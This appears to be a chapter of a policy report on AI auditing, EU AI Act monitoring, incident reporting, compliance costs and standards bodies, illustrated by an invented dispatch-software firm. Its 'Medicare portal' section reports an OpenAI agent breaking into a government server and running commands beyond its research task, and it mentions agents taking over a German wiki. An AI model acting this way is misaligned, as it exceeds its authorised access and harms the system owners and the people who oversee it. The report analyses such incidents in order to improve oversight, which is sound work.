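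The published audits also have faults. In the first 13 distinct reports, 96 per cent of the ratios were above 0.8, but employers with bad results had reason not to publish them, and a fifth of the ratios had missing information. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools might fall below 0.8 after allowing for applicants whose race or sex was unknown to the employer. In their example, if another 20 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women who did not advance, the women's rate would fall to 40 out of 120 and the ratio to 0.67.

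The measure can also miss unequal interview rates. For tools that give scores, auditors count how many people in each group score above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top few. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the audit ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and they are 16 men and 4 women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25.

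Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had not effectively established an auditing regime. Auditors found it hard to get the data, which often belonged to the software vendor rather than the employer who had hired them. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

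The AI Act avoids some of these mistakes. It places the main duties on providers, who have the data, and it has a central database, whereas New York's researchers had to search hundreds of websites. A provider must register any claim to the Article 6(3) exemption, but if it decides its tool isn't on the Annex III list, it registers nothing, and outsiders again can't tell whether it is right.

### Who pays the auditor

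In New York, employers hire their own auditors. Firms seeking ISO/IEC 42001 certification choose and pay their certifiers, and providers pay notified bodies. An auditor who is too strict may lose clients to a more lenient competitor.

The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from pollution control. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit than auditors whom the factories chose and paid, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect was due to payment alone. Pollution audits also have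 the advantage that a second inspector can repeat the measurements.

Accreditation and reputation help keep certifiers honest, as certifiers argue, but an accreditation body sees only a fraction of their audits, and customers rarely learn that a certifier was lenient until something goes wrong. The evaluators at the frontier developers have gone further by not taking payment from the companies they assess. METR took none from Anthropic for its November assessment, although it accepted free use of the models. Transluce takes none from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

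Anthropic considers evaluators independent if they hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. It pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work, but argues that the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal on government support by 15 December. Goodfire's independence from OpenAI is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like a contractor's, and cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

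An evaluator that refuses money can still lack independence in other ways. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would fail the rules for financial auditors because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. METR itself discloses these ties, and also that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The essay appeared before the October terms, which removed Anthropic's veto over publication but left it in control of access. METR's published disagreements are evidence against the suspicion that it simply approves what it sees, but they don't show how it would act if it might lose the access its work depends on by publishing a harsh report.

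Even a more independent auditor would need a method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" while nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about this that an auditor could confirm or refute. The objection applies less to narrower questions that an auditor can answer now, such as whether a developer ran the tests its framework requires or whether a monitor was switched on. The Illinois audits could usefully begin with those questions.

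The Gujarat method would also suit the example firm's market, because a second inspector can remeasure an error rate, just as with pollution. German counties could pay into a common fund, have it assign a tester to each product at random, and let the tester draw the calls from the counties' archives. The firm and its customers would then learn the error rate at the same time.

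## Monitoring, incident reports and changes after release

An audit or conformity assessment describes a system at the time it was examined. After emergency dispatch software is sold, for example, dispatchers get used to it, callers change how they describe emergencies, and suppliers update their models. Article 72 of the AI Act therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use, and to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Deployers must also monitor the system and inform the provider.

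### What a monitoring plan contains

In the Omnibus, the European Union replaced a compulsory template for the monitoring plan with a voluntary one, which the Commission must publish as part of guidance by 2 September 2027. The duties for Annex III systems begin three months later, so a careful firm will write its plan without waiting for the template.

Among the management standards, clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a firm to decide what to measure, how to measure it and when to analyse the results. NIST's Manage 4.1 adds user feedback, ways to override the system, and plans for responding to incidents and retiring it. Neither of these, nor clause 9.4 of draft EN 18286, sets a value at which a firm must act.

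The example firm derives its limits from its risk criteria (all figures about the firm are invented). By March 2028 it has six customers, four in Germany and two in Texas, each with 10,000 urgent calls a year. The criteria allow the software to seriously harm at most three people per 10,000 urgent calls, the same number as are harmed without it. Outages and calls ranked too high account for 1.2 of the three, which leaves 1.8 for urgent calls ranked too low. Dispatchers catch 85 per cent of those errors, and one in ten of the delays caused by the rest leads to serious harm. The software may therefore rank at most 1.2 per cent of urgent calls too low, since 10,000 × 0.012 × 0.15 × 0.1 = 1.8.

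| What the firm measures | How often | Value that triggers action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent calls ranked too low: sudden rise | Continuously, in blocks of 500 urgent calls | 11 errors in a block | Switch off the ranking and investigate |
| Urgent calls ranked too low: slow rise | Every quarter, about 15,000 urgent calls | 180 errors | Repeat the full accuracy test |
| Share of errors that dispatchers catch | Every quarter | Below 82 per cent | Retrain dispatchers or change the display |
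| Errors for callers with speech impairments | Every half-year, about 300 urgent calls | 7 errors | Test this group separately |
| Outages | Continuously | Five minutes | Take calls in order of arrival |

At an error rate of 1 per cent, a block of 500 contains five errors on average and reaches 11 about once in 75 blocks. With 120 blocks a year, the firm can expect one or two false alarms. A threshold lower than 11 would reveal problems sooner but would switch off a working system more often. Blocks of 500 are too small to reveal a rise to 1.2 per cent, so the firm also counts errors over each quarter.

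The firm relies on ambulance crews' later reports to know which calls were urgent. If nobody sent an ambulance, it may never learn whether the call was urgent.

### Four duties to report incidents

| Duty | What counts as an incident | When the clock starts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (providers of high-risk systems) | An incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
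| Code of Practice (signatories with systemic-risk models) | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | AI Office |
| California, SB 53 (frontier developers) | Death or injury from a stolen or altered model or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
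| New York, RAISE Act (large frontier developers, from 2027) | Much as in California | The developer learns of the incident | 72 hours | State office for frontier developers |

If one company develops both a model and the high-risk system built on it, the Omnibus mostly redirects the company's Article 73 serious-incident reports to the AI Office.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the EU definition of a serious incident. Misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and temporary downtime can be incidents or malfunctions, but the provider must report them only if they lead to one of the listed harms. The harm can be indirect. In one example, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor then misses an illness that would otherwise have been easy to find.

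The Commission's draft would limit reports of fundamental rights breaches to significant interference on a large scale, although the Act doesn't require a breach to be serious. This would keep minor cases away from the authorities, but a court might not accept a limit that the Act lacks. The limit is also hard to apply. If the example firm's software kept misranking callers with speech impairments twice as often as others, this could be reportable discrimination, but nobody has said how many callers must be affected for the scale to count as large.

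The draft also limits the two-day deadline for infrastructure. Operators of water, power and similar systems already report disruptions under other EU laws, so Article 73 would cover only breaches of rights for AI in those systems. Medical devices have a similar exception.

The consultation closed in November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. After the Omnibus, Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still described the guidance as a draft in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. The bank dates the reporting duty for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The Omnibus doesn't name Articles 72 and 73 among the rules it postpones, but the bank's reading makes sense because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until then.

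### A bad week

In March 2028, the example firm's supplier updates the language model without changing the version name or telling anyone. The share of urgent calls that the software ranks too low rises from 1 to 3 per cent.

The six centres together receive about 164 urgent calls a day, so the software now misranks about five a day. The 11th error comes after 367 urgent calls on average, so the alarm would typically sound on Wednesday if a new block began with the update. There is a 12 per cent chance that the block ends with fewer than 11 errors and the fault goes unnoticed for longer. A single centre would need almost two weeks to see 11 errors, so the firm can find faults much sooner by pooling its customers' data.

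At this error rate, 5.7 people per 10,000 urgent calls come to serious harm when the centres use the software, compared with three when they don't. The firm therefore has the centres switch off the ranking before it knows what is causing the errors.

The firm could have found the fault sooner. Its acceptance test uses 400 recorded life-threatening calls and allows two errors. A model that misranked 3 per cent of such calls would pass less than once in 2,000 attempts. But the firm ran the test only when the supplier announced a new version. It now runs the test every night on the live system. Because the recordings stay the same, a sudden change in the result points to a change in the software rather than in the callers.

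Article 20 of the Act requires the firm to tell its German customers about the fault. Because the software endangers people's health, the firm must also tell the German authority. Both duties apply even if nobody has been hurt. The firm's contracts determine its obligations to the centres in Texas.

On Thursday, a German centre discovers that a man with a heart attack waited eleven minutes on Tuesday and died. Under the Commission's draft, the centre has 24 hours to inform the firm, and must also inform the authority. If the firm did not answer within 24 hours, the centre would take on the firm's reporting duties. The firm must report as soon as it suspects a link between the software and the death, and no later than ten days after it learns of the death. If the centre calls on Thursday, the firm has until Sunday of the following week to submit at least a first report, which may be incomplete.

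A reasonable likelihood that the software contributed to the death is enough to require a report, so the firm should not wait just because the man might have died anyway. Nor should it wait because the dispatcher should have noticed the error. The draft excludes unexpected errors by users, but the firm had predicted in its own risk assessment that busy dispatchers would follow the ranking.

Next, the firm wants to restore the old model. During an investigation, Article 73(6) requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The European Commission lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files as possible alterations. The firm therefore copies its logs and sends the authority a short notice before restoring the old model. The faulty model runs on the supplier's servers, so the firm can't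 preserve it, and its supplier agreement should require the supplier to keep a copy.

The supplier may have to report the same death to the AI Office, because its model is above the EU threshold for systemic risk. If the man had called a centre in Texas, Article 73 would not have required a report, and the Texas AI statute has no comparable duty.

### Is the update a substantial modification?

A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not plan in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A change to the intended purpose also counts. A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment.

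The supplier's update probably meets the definition. The firm's technical file covered new model versions only if they had passed the acceptance test, and this one had not, so the change was unplanned. It also affected compliance, because the instructions for use specify an error rate below 1 per cent. The definition doesn't depend on who makes the change, and the firm remains the provider even though it didn't know about the update.

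If the firm restores the old version of the model, it is again selling the system it assessed. If it wants to keep the new version, it can adjust its prompts and repeat the full accuracy test. If the software passes, the firm can argue that it had planned for this kind of replacement in its file and so needs no new assessment. If it has to accept a higher error rate, it must correct the instructions for use and carry out a new assessment.

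The Act's exemption for older systems ends if their design changes significantly, and a recital treats such a change as equivalent to a substantial modification. A provider that counts on having until 2030 to comply could therefore lose the exemption because of an unannounced update by its supplier.

Contracts are the main protection against this. Article 25(4) doesn't expressly mention notice of updates, so the firm has to ask for it in its supplier agreement. The Omnibus strengthens the firm's position a little by making breaches of this article subject to fines.

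### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian institute. It then found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

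OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an address for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reports the prime minister's anger at the delay. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.

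None of the four duties in the table would clearly have required an earlier report. Article 73 covers high-risk systems on the EU market, and this agent was not one. California's definition requires injury, catastrophic harm or a model that deceives its developer, and no public information suggests that any of these occurred. New York's law uses a similar definition and was not yet in force.

The Code of Practice comes closest because it covers cybersecurity breaches. But Article 55 covers only models on the market, a limit that also complicates the Hugging Face case. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* suggests that the limit applies here too, because OpenAI says the Medicare breach happened during internal training and evaluation. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) see the same weakness more generally in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. They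 consider the Hugging Face breach reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be.

Even if the Code had applied, its effect would have been modest. OpenAI is known to have documented the case by 12 August, when 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email had passed. A five-day deadline running from that date would have saved 24 days. The report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, not to Services Australia, which needed to repair its server. Data breach laws usually place the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data, but Services Australia hadn't noticed the breach and so couldn't report it.

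A duty to warn the victim directly and a duty on developers to review their agents' logs promptly would have helped more. Without the review duty, deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of an incident favour companies that are slow to check.

### What counts as an incident, and what a report costs

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls an event an AI incident if it causes actual harm and an AI hazard if it could cause harm. By that definition, the Medicare breach may have been only a hazard. TNW describes a similar gap in the case of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents took over. If a model behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no measurable harm, no reporting deadline clearly applies, even though such cases can reveal a problem before it does harm. The EU's definition of a serious incident is hard to apply even where harm is obvious, and DLA Piper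 (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many of its terms are vague or undefined.

Reporting can also hurt the firm that does it. The risks Latham & Watkins lists include fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of turnover, public disclosure and civil claims. For a small company the lower of the two limits applies, so the example firm, with an invented turnover of 8 million euros, could be fined at most 240,000 euros. It would probably worry more about losing its next tender. A competitor that doesn't monitor its software would have nothing to report and might look safer.

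The European Commission tries to reassure developers of general-purpose models that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This helps, but a victim's family could still use the reported facts in court. US aviation offers more protection, because pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System can usually avoid a penalty. AI regulators could offer similar protection for reports of near misses, while keeping reports of deaths and serious harm compulsory.

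### Common reporting formats

As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The American state laws that followed each set their own rules. The paper also notes that proposed reporting systems have different goals, which sometimes conflict. A regulator that wants to punish negligence needs names and evidence, while one that wants firms to learn from each other needs many candid reports, which firms are more likely to write if nobody will use them in court.

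In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) find that most jurisdictions lack legal mandates, shared categories and standard procedures for AI incidents. They propose building these in layers, from laws through standards and assessment procedures to tools and certification. The order is sensible, but a common reporting form could be introduced before all five layers are in place.

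The OECD has published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, and the Commission wants to align its own reports with it where possible. Even so, the Commission has one template for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models with systemic risk. After the death in the example, the firm would send the first template to one authority, and its supplier would send the second to another. A shared case number would let both authorities see that they were investigating the same death.

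The example firm keeps one internal record for each incident, listing when it learned of the event, the software and model versions, the harm, the suspected cause and the people it has told. It can copy these entries into whichever form an authority requires. It also checks that its contacts at each authority and dispatch centre answer at weekends.

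## Costs, delays and the position of small firms

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply, so nobody has paid the full cost of meeting them. The available figures are forecasts, mostly from companies or from officials who wanted the law to pass.

### What 23 organisations expected

*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI. They had between 5 and 4,000 employees and included the French model developer Mistral, the German defence company Helsing, and firms in health care, law, finance and manufacturing.

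Some providers expected to spend about 100,000 euros a year on compliance staff, plus 10 to 20 per cent of the founders' or managers' time. A medical technology company estimated certification costs at more than 200,000 euros, and legal technology companies reported costs of 200,000 to 300,000 euros a year. The paper summarises these figures as 100,000 to 300,000 euros annually, but that range mixes expected and reported costs, and certification may not be an annual cost. The range also doesn't show how costs vary with company size.

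Most of the companies thought they could not be ready by August 2026, when the duties were then due to start. They estimated that a single standard takes 12 months to put into practice, even with outside help, and gave ISO/IEC 27001 as an example. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study on the OECD's AI website, gives 6 to 12 months. ISO/IEC 27001 covers a whole organisation, so a standard on logging alone may well take less time. Firms can also work on several standards at once, so multiplying 12 months by the 35 or so documents the committee was planning would overstate the total time.

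The interviews are more convincing on what companies did not know. One manufacturer could document how it had developed its system but did not know which methods of validating performance an authority would accept. Others were unsure what evidence they needed on bias and robustness. A health care company knew that medical device law covered its imaging tools, but not what would change when it added a language component. Companies familiar with medical device rules were less worried about the deadline, and some expected compliance to win customers' trust.

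Twenty-three organisations can't represent the whole industry, and the defence companies among them are largely outside the Act. The researchers also have their own interests. Kilian runs CertifAI, an AI testing company where Ebel also works, and sits on the board of the German AI Association. Jäck works for the policy institute of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that has invested in Mistral and Helsing. These interests partly conflict, because the association's members would gain from the delay the paper recommends, while a testing company gains from demanding requirements. The paper exaggerates one risk by warning providers of high-risk systems about fines of 35 million euros or 7 per cent of turnover. Those limits apply to prohibited uses of AI, and the limits for breaching the high-risk duties are much lower.

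### Why the estimates differ

When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost 6,000 to 7,000 euros for a typical high-risk system worth 170,000 euros, and verification another 3,000 to 7,500 euros. The companies in the interviews expected costs roughly ten to thirty times as high.

Much of the gap comes from what each side counted. The Commission's figure was for one AI system, while the companies estimated the yearly cost for a whole firm. The Commission's figure also left out the cost of setting up a quality management system, which the study behind it estimated at 193,000 to 330,000 euros, plus about 71,400 euros a year for maintenance. These amounts are close to what the companies said. A manufacturer that already has a quality management system would pay much less than a start-up that has none.

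Motives probably explain some of the rest. The Commission was defending a proposal, and the companies were talking to researchers who might help them get a postponement. Neither could accurately estimate what the tests would cost, because no standard specified them.

Estimates of how many companies will face these costs vary just as much. Kilian and colleagues report that 33 per cent of the 113 AI companies in a 2022 survey by the German AI Association and its partners had high-risk systems, at least twice the share the Commission expected.

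### A first-year budget

The example firm draws up two budgets for its ranking software. The amounts are invented, but the first two rows are based on the interviews, and the price range for standards comes from the same paper.

| Item | Basis | Lean budget (euros) | Cautious budget (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance lead | One full-time post | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Management time | 10 or 20 per cent of two directors who cost 150,000 each | 30,000 | 60,000 |
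| Engineers for logs, tests and the technical file | Half a post or a full post at 90,000 | 45,000 | 90,000 |
| Doctors who decide which test calls were urgent | 5,980 or 39,000 calls, two minutes each, at 80 an hour | 16,000 | 104,000 |
| Lawyers and outside security testers | Quotations | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Standards and drafts | Ten documents at 100 or 300 each | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | | 212,000 | 397,000 |

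The budgets differ most in the cost of the doctors. The lean budget pays for the test with 299 urgent calls, and the cautious budget pays for the test with 1,950. Even software with half the permitted error rate usually fails the smaller test, so the firm would be unwise to treat the lean budget as a saving. The firm may also have to pay the doctors again whenever it replaces the language model, which can happen every year.

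The firm would spend 3 to 5 per cent of its 8 million euro turnover on compliance. Because most of these costs stay the same however many customers a firm has, a competitor with the same product and a turnover of 2 million euros would spend 11 to 20 per cent. For a company with a turnover of a billion euros, the share would be negligible.

### How the standards fell behind

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025, 23 months later. The median time from request to finished standard was 28.5 months, according to a 2017 CEN document cited by Kilian and colleagues. The committee therefore had less time than usual, and its subject was unusually difficult. It had to write many of the texts from scratch, and its members struggled to agree on which new projects to start. The standards also depend on each other, so a change to the one on risk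 management can force changes to others.

The committee's work programme never matched the official deadline, even after the deadline was extended to August 2025. In early 2025 the committee forecast votes on quality management, cybersecurity and risk management between July and September 2026. The forecast for quality management was accurate, since CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 in July 2026.

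In February 2025, about a dozen European Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission told the European Ombudsman a year later that they had found problems with the standards' level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. Such a review improves the texts but adds to the committee's work.

At their meeting of 14 to 16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, as part of what they call an exceptional package of measures. The main objection is that this weakens the enquiry, the stage most useful to small organisations. A firm that can't send anyone to meetings for three years can still read a draft and comment on it, but its comments may now be left until the next edition. EN 18286 failed its enquiry, so the shortcut did not apply to it.

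### Postponing the duties

By then, Kilian and colleagues had recommended a delay of at least 12 months, and Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, had asked for 24 in its position paper *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*. The Commission could have written common specifications instead, but in February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so. It had already proposed the Omnibus in November 2025.

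Under that proposal, the duties for Annex III systems would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, or in December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. The Omnibus delays the duties by 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for AI in regulated products. Firms now know when the duties start, but the standards may not be ready by then.

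The case for the postponement is strongest for small firms. Without standards, a provider has to justify its own solution to each requirement, which Kilian and colleagues expected to involve expensive expert opinions. A large company can pay for these, but a small one may leave the market or guess at what complies. If it guesses wrong, the public gains little from applying the requirements earlier.

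The delay also harms people, although they can't be identified in advance. In the worst case in the example firm's risk assessment, where dispatchers catch only half of the software's errors, using the software seriously harms two more people a year in one county than dispatching without it, or two or three people over 16 months. Data protection, discrimination and liability law still apply in the meantime, but none requires a provider to prove its software's error rate before selling it. The delay is also unfair to companies that prepared early. Some of the growing start-ups interviewed had begun preparing in mid-2023 and paid for work that their competitors could put off.

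The extra time also does not solve the problem that companies complained about. Kilian and colleagues calculated that the original timetable left 6 to 8 months between the citation of the standards and the start of the duties. If the Commission cites the risk management standard in mid-April 2027, which is an optimistic date, providers will have seven and a half months. Only EN 18286, with more than 13 months, gives them the year they said they needed. A later deadline might also take some pressure off the committee, though ETUC expected in its December 2025 newsletter that the proposal would not significantly affect the committee's work.

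### Who sits on the committee

More than 300 experts from over 20 countries work in JTC 21, and over 1,000 take part through national committees. Membership is open in principle, but companies pay for their employees' time. If the example firm sent an engineer for one day a week, it would spend about 18,000 euros a year before travel (an invented figure). Other small firms would benefit from the engineer's work without paying for it, so each firm has a reason to leave the work to others. Few of the companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed took part, and several called the discussions one-sided.

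Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes the committee as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. Kroet (2025) reports in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* that the campaign group counted 143 members, 55 per cent of them from companies or consultancies. Academics made up 16 per cent and civil society 9 per cent. Gornet, in a 2025 doctoral thesis, also considers large multinationals over-represented in the European standards bodies.

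The European Commission disputes this, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. The two counts may differ because they cover different groups, and because a self-employed consultant could be classed as "independent" in one and as industry in the other. The questionnaire results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check them. Neither count shows who wrote the text, and one company that pays three people to draft full-time can have more influence than ten members who attend twice a year.

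The Commission also argues that drafting the standards requires people who build AI, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. Both points are true, but they justify including industry rather than giving it a majority. A better argument is that small firms and consumers also take part. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group.

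The EU pays for much of this work. Its grants cover all standards work, not only AI, and average 1.65 million euros a year for Small Business Standards, 1.37 million for ANEC, 833,000 for the environmental group ECOS and 366,000 for ETUC. Even so, these organisations told the Commission that the length and cost of the process make it hard for them to contribute. ECOS mostly just monitors the AI work.

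### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission was failing to keep the process open and balanced. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. It proposed rules similar to those for the Commission's own expert groups.

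The European Commission (2025) had already told the group that data protection and copyright prevented it from sharing membership lists and minutes with the public, and that anyone interested could join through a national standards body. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission added that its expert groups exclude people with conflicts of interest. If JTC 21 applied such a rule, it would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

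That is a good reason not to copy the whole rulebook, but it doesn't explain why affiliations have to be secret. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers on the committee, yet the Commission says the platform shows them only which national body appointed each expert. It is hard to see how the Commission can check the balance of interests without knowing who the experts work for. CEN and CENELEC have to report to the Commission every six months on how they involve small firms and civil society, so the Commission depends largely on their account.

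The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. Her decision still encourages the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and makes several suggestions.

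The European Ombudsman found in the Commission's favour, although it announced the decision under a headline about greater transparency. The inquiry was about the Commission's conduct, so the finding does not establish that the committee is balanced. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside its remit.

### Who may read the standards for free

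The American non-profit Public.Resource.Org and the Irish association Right to Know asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright. On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Commission.

The Court reasoned that a harmonised standard has legal effects because whoever follows it gets the presumption of conformity. Companies can prove compliance in other ways, but these may be difficult and expensive. The Court concluded that such standards are part of EU law and that the public interest in access to them overrides the commercial interest in selling them.

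The Commission applies the judgment only to standards cited in the Official Journal. On that reading, the example firm has been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since October 2026 instead of paying at least 149.80 euros for the German edition. It still has to buy the drafts it needs for everything else. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, adds that the Court did not decide whether the public may also see minutes and lists of participants. The Commission thinks the public may not see them, because these documents have no legal effect.

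Free access won't save the example firm much, since documents make up less than 1 per cent of either budget. All 35 or so planned documents would cost 3,500 to 10,500 euros at the prices Kilian and colleagues assume. Free access matters more to those who would never buy a standard, such as a disability association that wants to know what the example firm should have tested, and it also matters to start-ups that can't afford the whole set. A firm that hasn't read a standard can't explain why it departed from it, and Kilian and colleagues warn that authorities may treat a departure as a sign of non-compliance, although the law doesn't allow that conclusion.

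ISO and IEC sued the Commission on 6 December 2024 to protect their copyright in international standards that become part of harmonised ones. No judgment appears to be public yet. The case matters for AI because about two thirds of the committee's projects build on ISO/IEC documents or are developed jointly with ISO and IEC. The draft on logging, for instance, makes ISO/IEC 24970 part of its requirements. If ISO and IEC win, a firm might be able to read the European standard for free but have to buy the ISO/IEC document that contains the technical details. If they lose, they could stop contributing to European standards, and the committee would have to write even more itself.

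Sales of standards also help to fund the work of the bodies that publish them. If these bodies made up for lost sales by raising participation fees, small firms would spend less on documents but find it even harder to influence the standards.

### What would help small firms

Besides the simplified technical documentation and the lower limit on fines, the AI Act gives small firms free, priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test systems under an authority's supervision. Authorities cannot fine a firm under the Act for mistakes it makes there if it follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. Notified bodies must also consider a small firm's size when setting fees, but this doesn't help the example firm, which assesses itself.

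The companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed asked for at least two years to adapt, guidance with worked examples, and a contact at the authority who could answer questions. The paper also recommends direct grants for start-ups with no revenue yet. Grants would be more useful once somebody has settled which evidence is acceptable. Until then, the example firm can't tell whether an authority would accept the 16,000-euro test or expect the 104,000-euro one.

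Firms would probably save more by sharing the most expensive work than by filling in simpler forms. If five suppliers of dispatch software paid jointly for doctors to assess 39,000 calls, each would pay about 21,000 euros. A neutral organisation would have to keep the recordings from the suppliers and replace them regularly, but even with yearly replacement, each supplier would pay about a fifth of what it would pay alone.

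## Whether following standards makes AI safer

The example firm's cautious budget of almost 400,000 euros is worth spending only if it reduces harm to callers. Standards make AI safer if the firms that follow them cause less harm than they would have otherwise. Nobody can observe the same firm both with and without a standard, so researchers have to estimate the missing case from other firms.

Comparing firms that adopt a standard with those that don't can give the wrong answer, because careful firms may be more likely to adopt it. In an invented example, 100 careful suppliers of dispatch software misrank 1 per cent of urgent calls, 100 careless ones misrank 2 per cent, and a new standard changes neither rate. If 80 of the careful firms and 20 of the careless ones adopt the standard, the adopters' average error rate is 1.2 per cent and the others' is 1.8 per cent, so the standard would wrongly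 appear to cut errors by a third. The comparison can also make a standard look less effective than it is, if firms adopt it because a regulator has caught them breaking the rules.

### Injuries, pollution and data breaches

The best evidence comes from OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety standard that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks and correct failures, but sets no limit on the resulting harm. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. It found that workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001 had fewer injuries than comparable ones even before certification, so simply comparing the two groups would have exaggerated the standard's benefit.

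To isolate the effect of certification, the study matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in the two groups. If injuries fell from ten to six a year in the certified group and from ten to eight in the uncertified group, this method would credit certification with preventing two injuries a year, not four. The study estimates that certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24 per cent. Something other than certification could still explain these reductions. For example, a new plant manager might apply for the certificate and, in the same year, replace dangerous machines that he or she would have replaced anyway.

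*OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) studied 211 certified US manufacturers and also found that safety improved. The gains were larger where operations were complex and tightly coupled, so that a fault in one part quickly affects others. Sales growth and profitability rose too. Perhaps safer factories run better, but companies may also seek certification when business is going well, which would weaken the evidence that certification improved safety. Hedlund examined an older South African system and argues that companies committed to it had fewer fatal and permanently disabling injuries than manufacturers in general, though this finding has many uncertainties.

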